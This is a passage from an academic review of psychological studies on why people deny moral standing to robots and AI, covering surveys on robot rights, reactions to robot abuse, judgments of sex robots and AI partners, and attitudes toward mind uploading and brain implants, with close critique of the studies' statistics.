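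One of their outcomes was moral exclusion, a three-item measure of how far people refuse to apply standards such as fairness to artificial beings. It correlated at −0.81 with support for six policies on AI rights, so it is a reasonable stand-in for opposition to those rights. Another outcome was how much mind people expected future AIs to have. Positive coefficients in the middle column of this table mean more exclusion.

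| Predictor | β for moral exclusion | β for mind in future AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Techno-animism | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| Science-fiction fandom | −0.36 | 0.30 |
| Positive emotions toward AI | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| Perceived human–AI overlap | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Negative emotions toward AI | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Threat to human identity | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Substratism has the largest coefficient for exclusion, but this largely shows that people answer similar questions in similar ways. One of the six substratism items is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans," and anyone who agrees with that is already close to excluding them from fairness. The survey does not explain why people think artificial beings count for less, but Pauketat and Anthis found that substratism correlated only weakly (0.16) with a general preference for social hierarchy, so it seems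 to be more than a preference for ranking some groups above others.

Participants rated how strongly they felt thirteen emotions, including disgust, toward robots and AI, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (very much). Pauketat and Anthis averaged disgust with contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety, but not envy, into an index of negative emotion. The index predicted neither exclusion nor expected mind. For each extra point of negative emotion, exclusion changed by somewhere between −0.19 and 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, so if negative feelings increase exclusion at all, they do so only slightly.

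Disgust itself could still matter. The index has six items and an internal consistency of 0.86, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between items. Someone's disgust at AI therefore only roughly predicts their fear of it, and averaging the items could hide a link specific to disgust. The disgust rating also measures disgust at AI rather than disgust sensitivity, which is a person's general tendency to feel disgust.

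The order in which Pauketat and Anthis added their blocks of predictors also matters. Each coefficient in the table comes from the step at which that predictor was first added, and emotions were added last, after substratism. If disgust at AI works by leading people to think that artificial beings count for less, its coefficient would not include that effect, because the model already controlled for substratism.

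However, the researchers added positive emotions at the same late step, and these still had a coefficient of −0.29. When the researchers sorted participants into three clusters, the 110 people who gave AI the least moral consideration were also low in positive emotion. Opponents in this sample look more like people who feel no warmth toward AI than people who are disgusted by it.

Techno-animism, the attribution of spirit or life to technology, is more directly about categories. One of its survey items is that the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are "vague and interchangeable", which is almost the opposite of treating the line between humans and machines as fixed. People who agreed with such items were much less likely to exclude AI. The category-violation explanation predicts this, but these people also expected future AIs to have more of a mind, so the mind-attribution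 explanation can account for the result too.

Pauketat and Anthis measured identity threat by asking participants whether robots are challenging "the very essence of what it means to be human". If the category-violation explanation is right, people who feel this threat should exclude AI more, but they did not. However, the three items had an internal consistency of only 0.50, so the lack of a relationship may just reflect a bad measure. Pauketat and Anthis also found signs of a curved relationship between identity threat and several outcomes, including policy support, which a linear coefficient would miss.

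The survey can't show which of the two explanations is right, because it treated mind perception as an outcome and never as a predictor. However, respondents' expectations that future AIs will have minds were closely connected to their support for AI rights policies, with a correlation of 0.60, or 36% shared variation.

### The United States and Japan

In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan to learn whether they think it is wrong to hurt or mistreat a robot, a view the researchers call moral care. They took 13 short stories about cruelty from an existing set, replaced the human victim with a robot, and asked participants to rate how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. In one story, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. Participants first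 saw pictures of three humanoid robots so they would imagine similar machines.

Japanese participants showed more moral care than Americans by 0.54 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Japanese participant scored above roughly 70% of the Americans. The Americans scored higher on empathy, so a general lack of concern for others does not explain the gap. A habit among Japanese participants of choosing high numbers does not explain it either, because the Americans also scored higher on religious belief and on anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the centre of the world and their welfare comes first.

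In the United States, the best predictor of moral care for robots was anthropocentrism, and more anthropocentric people showed less care (β = −0.22). In Japan, it was animism, the tendency to treat objects as if they were alive or had souls, and more animistic people showed more care (β = 0.19). Ikari and colleagues relate this difference to religion. In Genesis, God makes humans in his image and puts them above the rest of creation, while in Shinto people are one part of nature.

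Among Americans, animism was associated with very slightly less care for robots (β = −0.06). This doesn't fit the mind-attribution explanation well, because people who readily see life in objects should be readier to see it in a robot. Ikari and colleagues suggest that in a culture with a sharp line between human and machine, robots that seem close to human may put people off, as in the uncanny valley, but so small a coefficient is weak evidence for this. The techno-animists in the survey by Pauketat and Anthis were also Americans, and they were much more inclusive than average. The results may differ because of the questions asked. Ikari and colleagues asked about handmade objects and whether the ocean is conscious, and someone who feels that the ocean is alive could easily think of a robot as lifeless by contrast.

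The survey by Ikari and colleagues did not measure purity. Its stories come from the care foundation and measure the outcome, care for robots. The results on religion still matter for purity because purity scores overlap so much with religiosity. Americans with stronger religious beliefs showed slightly less care for robots (β = −0.07), and Japanese people with stronger beliefs showed slightly more (β = 0.08). Neither link remained once the model included anthropocentrism and animism. If a purity score predicted opposition only because it stood in for religion, the link should be weak in the United States and perhaps reversed in Japan.

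Anthropocentrism also differs from a concern about categories, since a person can rank humans first without minding if the line between humans and machines blurs. And people who call it unacceptable to shoot at a robot may not think the robot has rights, since it may well be somebody's property.

### Moral foundations and robot abuse

One survey gave participants a purity questionnaire and also asked them about protecting robots. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people one of three roughly 35-second videos. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laugh as they kick and push over a robot, which is two-legged in one video and humanoid in the other. Participants reported how angry they felt and how willing they would be to stand near the robot, befriend it or confide in it. They also answered open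 questions, including whether society should have laws to protect robots.

The type of robot made the clearest difference. People who saw the two-legged or humanoid robot were about 1.1 points angrier than those who saw the spider, and more willing to befriend the robot they saw. The acts also differed, but dismembering the spider is hardly milder than kicking a robot, so the weak reaction to it is striking. The category-violation explanation predicts that humanlike machines provoke more hostility, but here they got more sympathy. However, none of the three looked very human to participants, so the study did not test robots humanlike enough that Mori would have expected people to recoil.

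Willingness to be physically near the robot varied with participants' moral foundations. Those with what Yang and colleagues call low progressivism, who give relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, were less willing (5.46 against 5.97), a modest gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. People typically keep their distance from things that disgust them, but also from things that frighten them, and the way Yang and colleagues scored the questionnaire makes it impossible to tell whether purity was involved.

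They averaged loyalty, authority and purity into one binding score and subtracted it from the average of care and fairness:

progressivism = (care + fairness) / 2 − (loyalty + authority + purity) / 3

They then split the sample into a high and a low group at the median progressivism score, 1.63. Anna and Ben, two invented people, both score 6 on care and fairness. Anna scores 6 on purity, 3 on loyalty and 4 on authority, so her binding score is 4.33 and her progressivism is 1.67. Ben scores 2 on purity and 6 on both loyalty and authority, so his binding score is 4.67 and his progressivism is 1.33. This puts Anna in the high group and Ben in the low one. If the low group keeps its distance from robots, that could be because of people like Ben, who care little about purity.

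Someone can also enter the low group by caring little about harm and fairness, without scoring high on any binding foundation. The split also discards information, because it puts a person at 1.62 in a different group from a person at 1.64 but in the same group as a person at −2. When scores are bell-shaped, splitting a predictor at the median shrinks its correlations by about 20%, which loses as much precision as discarding more than a third of the participants. Yang and colleagues could fix much of this by reanalysing their data with five separate scores, although the binding foundations are probably too closely correlated for a sample of 201 people to separate them well.

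In the open answers, nearly everyone who saw the spider robot rejected special protection, whatever their moral outlook, and one person pointed out that property law already covers robots. About 40% of the low-progressivism participants who saw the other two robots supported some form of legal protection, and 60% opposed it. High-progressivism participants who saw those robots often made their support conditional: "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws."

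People who rejected protection said that robots are not alive, feel no pain or belong to someone. In the answers that Yang and colleagues quote, nobody complained that robot rights would be unnatural or degrading. This seems to favour the mind-attribution explanation, although "not alive" can mean either that the robot has no feelings or that it is the wrong kind of thing, and several people gave both reasons in one sentence. People may also be unaware of their disgust or reluctant to give it as a reason.

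Many participants condemned the abuse without saying that the robot had any moral claim of its own. They said it reflected badly on the people kicking the robot, or that someone who bullies a machine might bully a child. This would explain why people who oppose nearly every other robot right still support protecting robots from cruelty.

### Whether purity applies to robots

A concern for purity might have little to do with robot rights. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of how people imagine humans treating robots well or badly, points out that purity is by definition tied to the integrity of living bodies. A hospital robot can carry bacteria, but letting robots vote would not contaminate anyone, so someone could score at the top of a purity questionnaire and see nothing impure in the idea.

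On the same study's interpretation, people grant robots moral standing when they play down the boundary between human and machine, and deny it when they insist on that boundary. This is the category-violation explanation without disgust. Because it comes from interpreting what people wrote, it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. People may also insist on the boundary because they think only humans feel.

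*Toward a predictive model of moral concern (2026)* describes a plan to test all the predictors of moral concern proposed in earlier research together, on 800 Americans. If the study includes robots among the targets and purity among the predictors, it may supply the missing comparison. The sample could still be too small. In the previous section's invented example, purity had a coefficient of 0.10 after controlling for religiosity. An ordinary regression with those two predictors would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The chance would be slightly above 50% with 800 people and about 25% with the 283 whom Pauketat and Anthis analysed.

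## Judgments of sex robots and AI partners

Psychological studies of sex with robots have measured purity and disgust directly, unlike the surveys on robot rights. Objecting to sex with robots is different from objecting to rights for them. A ban on sex robots would restrict their users, and the same person could support both that ban and a law against torturing household robots. Even the marriage item on the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale is about robots marrying each other rather than humans. But if blurring the line between human and machine disgusts people in any context, sex with robots should disgust them.

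### A brothel in 2035

*Moral psychology of sex robots* (Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in Helsinki libraries, with 172 and 260 participants. Participants filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and other scales, then read a short story set in 2035. In the story, someone bored on a work trip to a European city visits a legal brothel, checks that it is hygienic, books an hour and pays in cash. The story doesn't describe any sex.

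Each participant read one version. The client was either married or single, and a sign announced either that all the workers were real humans or that nobody could tell the robots from real humans. In the first experiment the client was always a man and the sign referred to women. In the second, some clients were women. Participants then used scales from 1 to 7 to rate the client's actions (such as whether they were wrong or disgusting), the purchase of sex (such as whether it should be illegal) and the client's character (such as whether the client was selfish).

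The table shows average condemnation in the second experiment, giving men's and women's ratings equal weight.

| Client and worker | Actions | Purchase | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married client, human worker | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Married client, robot | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Single client, human worker | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Single client, robot | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Participants condemned clients of robots less than clients of humans, but most of the difference comes from married clients. Choosing a robot over a human reduced condemnation by 0.8 to 1.0 points for a married client, but made a difference of only 0.1 to 0.3 points for a single one. The first experiment had the same pattern but was too small to establish it. The most likely reason for the pattern is that people see sex with a robot as a milder form of cheating. They do seem to consider it cheating, because they judged a married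 person's visit to a robot more harshly than a single person's visit to a human.

If people objected to mixing human and machine, a robot that nobody can tell from a human should have drawn harsher judgments. Single clients are the best comparison because they betray nobody, and participants judged the robot's single clients about as harshly as the human worker's, or slightly less. This is evidence against a strong version of the category-violation explanation, but it is not conclusive, because paying a human for sex raises other objections, such as exploitation. Participants might have condemned one client for exploiting a woman and the other, about equally strongly, for sleeping with a machine. A story about a single person's unpaid one-night stand, with either a human or a robot, would avoid this problem.

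### Purity

In the second experiment, purity was the only moral foundation that predicted condemnation. With the other four held constant, each extra point of purity on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.51 more points of condemnation for the client's actions, 0.47 for the purchase and 0.33 for the client's character. At that rate, someone who scored 6 on purity would condemn the client's actions about two points more than someone who scored 2.

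Koverola and colleagues found no sign in this experiment that the link between purity concerns and condemnation was stronger or weaker when the worker was a robot rather than a human. The category-violation explanation has difficulty accounting for this, because people who cared about purity also condemned visits to human sex workers, which cross no line between human and machine. Anyone who agrees with the purity item on chastity has an obvious reason to disapprove of brothels, whether the workers are humans or robots. The sexual conservatism account, in which disgust-prone people hold traditional views about sex in general, therefore explains the purity result at least as well. Similarly, participants who were more open to sex without commitment condemned the client less in every version of the story.

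The first experiment had given the category-violation explanation a little more support. Purity predicted condemnation of the client's actions (0.25) and of the purchase (0.34), but concern about harm predicted both at least as strongly (0.43 and 0.37), and no foundation predicted condemnation of the client's character. For the purchase, the slope on purity was steepest when the worker was a robot, at 0.64. If that difference were real, it would fit the category-violation explanation, which predicts that purity-minded people have an extra objection when a machine takes the human's place.

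The evidence for the difference is weak, however. Koverola and colleagues estimated it at 0.30, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.63 (p = 0.07). They had no prior hypothesis about it, and a difference like this could have appeared in any of fifteen combinations of five foundations and three outcomes. If there were no real differences, fifteen independent tests would still have about a 66% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.07 or lower. The tests in this experiment overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a single result at that level is still little evidence of a real difference.

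The second experiment does not rule out the difference either. The precision of its purity estimates suggests that it could have measured a gap between the human and robot slopes only to within about 0.36 points. If the true gap were 0.30, an experiment of that size would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. So purity predicts condemnation of sex with robots, but these data don't establish whether that link is stronger when the partner is a robot rather than a human.

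### A robot without a mind

The example story in Koverola and colleagues' paper describes the robots as "still lacking any kind of consciousness or self-awareness". Participants who accepted this could not have condemned the client for hurting the robot. Some still condemned the client, so their disapproval did not depend on the robot being able to feel.

This does not count against the mind-attribution explanation of opposition to robot rights, which concerns why people refuse to protect machines and does not imply that they will approve of everything done with one. Someone can think that robots have no rights because they feel nothing and also that sleeping with one degrades the person. The story does show that people can object morally to how a machine is used without holding any belief about its mind. If objections of that kind also applied to robot rights, teaching people that robots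 feel would not remove them. The story does not show whether they do apply, because none of the participants said what the robots were owed.

### Sexual disgust and fear of infection

Participants in the second experiment also completed the Three-Domain Disgust Scale. When Koverola and colleagues entered all three domains together, only sexual disgust predicted condemnation, with slopes of 0.53 for the client's actions, 0.54 for the purchase and 0.28 for the client's character. As with purity, they reported no sign that the slopes differed between human and robot workers. People who dislike overhearing strangers have sex also dislike brothels, but this association is not very surprising and is little evidence of how people judge machines.

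Pathogen disgust predicted condemnation only when a married client visited a human worker, with slopes of 0.48 and 0.30 on two of the three measures. Koverola and colleagues suggest that people link sex work with infection and robots with cleanliness, but note that this does not explain why the client's marriage should matter. They wonder whether people see marriage as an idealised bond that needs protection from germs. A more ordinary explanation is that a married client may infect a spouse who never agreed to the risk. The result may also be a fluke, since the researchers found it while exploring several subscales and outcomes, with only about 65 people reading each of the four combinations.

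If humanlike robots set off false alarms in the behavioural immune system, which evolved to help people avoid disease, then squeamish people should judge clients who have sex with the robots more harshly. Koverola and colleagues found no such link. But their participants only read that the robots looked human, and never saw a waxy face or a jerky movement. A perfect imitation would have no such oddities to trigger the system, so the experiment tested reactions to the idea of sex with a robot more than reactions to the sight of one.

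Many people may use "disgusting" to mean that they disapprove, as Gray and colleagues suspected of the word "impure". In the second experiment, participants' ratings of the client's action as disgusting averaged 3.2, below the midpoint of 4. These ratings were closely related to ratings of the action as "wrong" and "immoral", with a correlation of about 0.8 for each, inferred from the statistics. Fear and sadness at the client's actions fitted the rest of the scale less closely.

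### Whether people count it as sex

Koverola and colleagues found that purity, sexual disgust and gender predict attitudes to both sex with a robot and sex with another human. They conclude that people see sex with a robot as closer to sex with another human than to masturbation. This seems a little hasty, because someone who is easily disgusted by sex may well disapprove of masturbation too. The same factors would then predict attitudes to sex with a robot even if people saw it as closer to masturbation. The experiments had no version in which the client used a vibrator, which would have allowed a comparison with masturbation.

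*Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* (2016), by Scheutz and Arnold, was the first exploratory survey of public opinion on sex robots. According to *The Attitudes of Therapists and Physicians on the Use of Sex Robots*, its 100 American respondents thought of sex with a robot as more like masturbation or using a vibrator than like sex with a human. They approved of many uses, including robots as an alternative to prostitution, and rejected only a few, such as robots resembling children. Participants' judgments of the married clients in Helsinki suggest that sex with a robot falls somewhere between masturbation and sex with a human, since they considered it less of a betrayal than sex with a human but still a betrayal to some degree.

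### Disgust at people who use sex technology

*Gross Double Standard!* (Williams, Petruzzello and O'Sullivan, 2025) reports an online survey of 371 adults. Participants rated how disgusting they found a man or a woman using sex toys, erotic chatbots and sex robots, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They rated sex toys the least disgusting, followed by erotic chatbots and then sex robots, according to Dolan's news report on the study, *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use* (2025). Average ratings were around or below the midpoint, even for robots.

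Participants found the chatbot more disgusting than the sex toy, even though a chatbot has no body and a sex toy touches someone's genitals. A simple aversion to germs would produce the opposite ranking. The ranking instead matches how humanlike the technologies are, as the category-violation explanation predicts.

But people may instead be reacting to how closely the act resembles illicit sex with a person. Separating these possibilities requires adding a human to the comparison. If people object to mixing human and machine, they should judge sex with the robot more harshly than sex with the human or use of the toy. If they object to the resemblance to illicit sex, disapproval should rise from toy to robot to human. The Helsinki results favour the second pattern, at least for married clients. This comparison is only suggestive, because it combines two studies that asked different populations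 different questions. The three technologies also differ in familiarity, which alone could produce the same order, since vibrators have been around for a long time and sex robots are still rare.

Both male and female participants also rated men who used the technology as more disgusting than women who did. The gap was widest for sex toys, the least humanlike of the three technologies. The category-violation explanation cannot account for the gap, because a man using a sex toy blurs the line between human and machine no more than a woman using one does. Williams and colleagues suggest that people expect men to be able to find a partner and see a man's use of a device as a failure to do so. If they are right, some of the disgust participants reported is closer to contempt.

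The direction of this double standard varies between studies. In Helsinki, participants judged female clients' characters about 0.3 points more harshly than male clients'. PsyPost reports that in other research Petruzzello worked on, which didn't involve machines, people high in disgust sensitivity were harder on sexually open women and kinder to sexually open men. Williams and colleagues found the reverse for technology in their sample as a whole. However, they asked how disgusting each act was, and an act's average rating cannot show whether disgust-prone people are the ones who object to it. They also used a single disgust rating, so participants worried about hygiene and those who thought the act immoral could have given the same answer.

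Robots seem to cause more unease when their purpose is sexual. In an experiment reported in *Otakuism and the Appeal of Sex Robots* (2019), participants rated a sex robot eerier than a nursing robot (3.19 against 2.22). This counts against the view that people recoil from robots as such, though a nursing robot may also seem less humanlike or more useful. The sex robot was not significantly eerier than a genetically modified organism (3.00), which has nothing to do with sex or the line between humans and machines, so eeriness ratings may partly reflect a more general unease about new technology.

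Science-fiction fans in the first Helsinki experiment were more lenient toward married clients who visited robots. Koverola and colleagues suspect that stories about robots get people used to the idea, but they acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may have liked robots to begin with.

### Cheating with a chatbot

Far more people have a romance with a chatbot than have sex with a robot, so people judging AI partners might be judging something a friend or spouse really does. Many of these judgments are about infidelity. News Arena's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026) describes preliminary results from a survey of 1,815 Canadian adults. About half said that a partner's use of a romantic AI companion would be cheating, and roughly three-quarters said they would react negatively.

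The respondents also reacted more negatively to AI companions than to sex toys or AI pornography, and about as negatively as to dating apps and webcamming, which both involve another person. They therefore judged an AI companion roughly as harshly as a human rival. An objection to mixing human and machine could have made them judge the AI companion more harshly, because a human rival breaks the couple's agreement without crossing the boundary between human and machine.

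Judgments of cheating were more common among religious people, social conservatives and people on the political right. Because purity scores overlap so heavily with religiosity, a purity questionnaire would probably have predicted these judgments too, whether or not anyone felt disgust. Other differences fit a concern with exclusivity better than a concern with purity. People in non-monogamous relationships were about half as likely as people in committed monogamous ones to call it cheating, although they may also be more liberal about sex in general. The youngest adults tended to react more negatively than older ones, which does not fit well with the idea that people object because chatbots are unfamiliar.

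In a national study of American singles by DatingAdvice.com and the Kinsey Institute, nearly a third said that sexting with an AI is infidelity, and 29% said the same of a romantic connection with one, according to VICE. VICE also reports that 61% see either as cheating, but that figure appears to be the sum of the two percentages, which would count anyone who gave both answers twice.

Jealousy, which a person could feel without any disgust, can also explain why people are harder on some robots than on others. In a vignette study, *Friends, Lovers or Nothing* (2020), women had less positive views of robots than men did, especially of sex robots. *Human–Robot Interaction and Sexbots* (2020), a literature review, reports that women minded a partner having a sex robot more than a partner having a platonic love robot.

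People can judge a romance with an AI to be infidelity without deciding whether the AI has a mind. The Institute for Family Studies argues that the excuse "it's only AI" may seem hollow, because a romantic exchange with a chatbot reads just like one with a lover. On this view, users betray their spouses by what they do, which includes complaining about them to the AI, and by hiding it. News Arena reports that nearly two-thirds of people who used AI companions romantically hid this from their partners. If people object to the secrecy, telling the partner should remove much of their objection, but people disgusted by the relationship would have no reason to feel better about it once the partner knew.

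### Lonely, deluded or creepy

People who aren't cheating on a spouse also face disapproval for having AI partners. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one user described videos that mocked people with AI partners, with comments saying that they use AI "because no one loves them". Another said the worst part of the relationship was being unable to tell anyone. Users interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) also hid their relationships from friends and family, so that nobody would call them "delusional" or emotionally deficient.

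None of this sounds much like a concern about purity. The remark that nobody loves these people expresses pity at best, and more often contempt. It depends on a belief about their lives that may be false. Fortune (2023) describes early research that found no significant connection between loneliness and a preference for sex robots. That research may not apply to chatbots, which people often use for company. Even so, someone who pities the users of AI companions should change their mind about a user who turns out to have plenty of friends.

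Calling a user delusional is a judgment about minds, because it implies that the machine does not love the user back and that the user has failed to notice. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments, describes a scholarly version of the same complaint, that machines perform care without experiencing it. Some commenters replied that human relationships are often dishonest and transactional too, and asked why they should be the standard. These commenters accept that the AI may feel nothing but dispute how much that matters.

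"Creepy", another label in the YouTube comments, comes closest to disgust. But Royzman and colleagues classed feeling creeped out as a kind of fear, so even this word is weak evidence of disgust. The YouTube study interprets both labels as ways of drawing a boundary around legitimate love and excluding some people from it. Douglas might have recognised this boundary, but it separates respectable relationships from disreputable ones, and people have drawn similar boundaries against human couples.

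*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users of romantic chatbots worried mostly about their emotional and mental health. Far fewer posts asked whether an AI romance was morally wrong, for example because it was infidelity or abuse of the bot. One user asked both whether falling in love with an AI was wrong and whether it was good for their mental health. People who find AI romance repulsive are unlikely to use these chatbots, so the study probably leaves out their opinions. The interviews have a related weakness, because users who keep their AI relationships secret have only a rough idea of what others would think of them.

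Researchers should be able to tell these reactions apart by removing the reasons for them. Participants could read about a single woman with many friends who knows her chatbot is a program and flirts with it for half an hour a week. She has nobody to betray, and there is little reason to pity her or fear for her health. If participants still disapprove, and those high in disgust sensitivity disapprove most, disgust becomes a plausible explanation. Researchers would also want a version in which she flirts with a human stranger online, because participants who disapprove equally of both are probably just conservative about flirting.

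Believing that a chatbot has feelings could make people more or less approving of AI romance. If the chatbot had feelings, its user would no longer be deluded about being loved, and the complaint that the love is one-sided would no longer hold. But a jealous spouse would then have a rival who wants their partner, and an outsider might ask whether the chatbot had agreed to the relationship. An experiment that told people a chatbot could feel, and found no change in their average approval, might have missed two large effects that cancelled out.

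## Mind uploading and other mixtures of human and machine

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind into a computer, which would run a copy of the brain detailed enough to think and feel as the person did. Unlike a visit to a robot brothel, uploading turns a human into a machine. It also involves no sex, betrayal or payment, so anyone who condemns it must have another reason.

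*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 952 people, on who condemns mind uploading. It opens with a passage by the writer Mark O'Connell, who felt disgust at uploading and attributed it to "the conjunction of two ostensibly irreconcilable systems of imagery", flesh and machinery. This is close to Douglas's idea of matter out of place, so the category-violation explanation should apply well to uploading.

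### The scientist in the computer

Participants read a story adapted from a 1988 book by Hans Moravec. A scientist injects himself with nano-machines, which travel to his brain and replace his neurons one by one. A computer copies what each neuron does. When the copy is complete, the nano-machines shut down, the scientist's body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Because the process destroys the brain, participants didn't have to wonder which of two scientists was the real one. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about the scientist, for example that he was irresponsible or that what he did should be illegal.

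The first study was a pilot with 268 Americans recruited online. With religiosity and interest in science fiction held constant, each extra point on the purity scale (scored from 1 to 7 here) was associated with 0.25 more points of condemnation, so someone who scored 6 on purity would condemn the scientist about one point more than someone who scored 2. Religiosity therefore does not seem to account for the whole link between purity and condemnation. Each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.11 more points of condemnation, and each extra point of interest in science fiction with 0.10 fewer.

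Fear of infection, measured by how easily participants said they catch diseases and how much germs bother them, did not predict how harshly they judged a man who fills his blood with tiny foreign bodies. Skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes did not predict condemnation either. But that skill has little to do with whether someone would credit a computer with a mind, so this result does not test the mind-attribution explanation.

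### Computer, android, chimpanzee or artificial brain

In Study 1, 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, read the story with one of four endings, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Laakasuo and colleagues thought people might tolerate the android and the chimpanzee better because those bodies are more familiar, but the ending made no detectable difference (F(3, 156) = 1.45). If the ending had no effect, the four groups' averages would still differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time.

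The researchers conclude that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind goes. That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with about 40 people per ending, which has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two endings only if the difference is a little over 0.6 standard deviations. If people disapproved of the android more than the computer by 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it.

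The null result would have been hard to interpret even with a much larger sample. In all four versions, nano-machines replace the scientist's neurons, so he is already a mixture of human and machine before his mind is transferred. The chimpanzee ending also crosses the line between human and animal. If people object to any breach of the boundary around the human species, as *Crossing Species Boundaries* suggests, all four endings should bother them, perhaps equally. The null result does count against the narrower view that people object specifically to the scientist ending up as a machine, because a chimpanzee is not a machine.

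The experiment should have included an ending that crosses no such boundary, such as one where the scientist wakes up in a healthy human body grown from his own cells, with living cells used in place of nano-machines. If participants had condemned that ending just as much, they would probably have been objecting to a reckless experiment or to meddling with a mind.

Purity again predicted disapproval in Study 1, where each additional point on the purity scale went with 0.27 points more disapproval. That estimate did not account for religiosity. With religiosity and nine other measures included, it fell to 0.23, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.49, so the Finnish data are only just compatible with no link. The pilot is therefore better evidence that purity matters beyond religion.

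### Sexual disgust enters

Study 2, with 221 visitors to the same library, was designed to rule out some features of the story as sources of disgust. The scientist swallowed the nano-machines in a capsule, because a needle through the skin can itself be disgusting. In some versions his heart stopped along with his brain, and in others it kept beating. Some versions also described how he felt after the transfer. None of this changed approval. The description of his feelings may not be a good test of mind attribution, because the scientist wakes up in every version, and participants who read nothing about his feelings could still have assumed he had some.

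This time participants also completed the Three-Domain Disgust Scale. Sexual disgust predicted disapproval, while pathogen and moral disgust did not. Study 3 repeated the questions online with 303 members of Finnish student associations. The table shows how much disapproval rose with each additional point of purity or sexual disgust, with margins of error in brackets. In Studies 2 and 3, purity and sexual disgust were in the same equation.

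| Study | Purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 268 Americans | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | No result reported |
| Study 1, 160 library visitors | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.49) | Not measured |
| Study 2, 221 library visitors | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) |
| Study 3, 303 students | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.28) |

Purity is the only moral foundation that predicted disapproval in all four studies, and four results in the same direction from two countries are unlikely to be a fluke. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that an equation with twelve predictors has about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive, and they dismiss their scattered results for fairness, authority and care for that reason. They may have been too quick to dismiss care, which predicted disapproval in both library samples about as strongly as purity did. Someone who worries about harm has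 good reason to be alarmed by a story in which a man's body collapses.

The links are modest, though, and few participants seem to have been revolted. Average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were fell between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7. In Study 3, purity, sexual disgust and science-fiction interest together accounted for only 9% of the variation in approval.

### Why sexual disgust?

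The story involves no sex, so the link with sexual disgust needs explaining. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a news release from the University of Helsinki, Laakasuo suggests that the reason is reproduction, because nobody could have children with a digitised person, and digital minds could multiply by copying themselves, which would make sex obsolete. The journal article suggests instead that some items on the sexual disgust scale describe being treated as an object, for example in the sexual fantasies of someone one dislikes, and participants may have felt that the scientist was treating his own mind as an object.

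Gender may explain part of the link between sexual disgust and disapproval of uploading. Women score higher on sexual disgust than men, and women in Study 2 were less approving of uploading by 0.61 points. Adjusting for interest in science fiction reduced that gap to 0.29 points, which was no longer statistically significant. But the equations that include sexual disgust leave out gender, so the disgust coefficient may include part of any remaining gender difference.

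In Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, the link appears again in a sample of 1,007 English speakers, who read much the same story. Sexual disgust correlated at −0.32 with approval of uploading, and pathogen disgust at only −0.08. Because the two kinds of disgust correlate with each other at 0.40, even the small figure for pathogen disgust is misleading. In an equation with both, the standardised coefficient for pathogen disgust is

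(−0.08 + 0.32 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.06

which is indistinguishable from zero and has the opposite sign. The coefficient for sexual disgust is about −0.34. So the pattern from Finland holds up well in a larger sample, and it is bad news for the theory that squeamishness about germs spills over onto strange technology.

Participants also judged the dilemmas about harming one person to save others. Sexual disgust correlated almost as strongly with acceptance of such harm (−0.25) as with approval of uploading (−0.32), which suggests that it may partly reflect a general moral strictness. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation with uploading is still about −0.27 when the dilemma answers are held constant.

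Conservatism could also explain the link between sexual disgust and opposition to uploading. When Laakasuo and colleagues added political orientation to their model, conservatives were more opposed to uploading, and sexual disgust still predicted opposition. However, they measured politics with a single question. Someone can be left-wing about taxes and traditional about sex, so this test does not rule out sexual conservatism as the explanation. The 2021 paper reports no purity scores, so it does not replicate the purity result.

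### Brain implants

Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022), in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, ran six experiments on a milder mixture of human and machine. Participants judged people with brain implants that improved their memory, intelligence or emotional stability. They generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of those that raised someone to the best performance a human can reach. They were more opposed to implants that took someone beyond human limits.

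The medical implant bothered people less than the superhuman one, so they seem to care about what an implant does rather than whether it puts machinery into a human brain. A defender of the category-violation explanation could fairly reply that the boundary is the limit of human ability, which only the superhuman implant crosses. But this changes the theory, because the boundary would then separate ordinary humans from superhumans, and a robot of average ability would not cross it. Participants may also have thought that superhuman implants give their owners an unfair advantage, which has nothing to do with categories.

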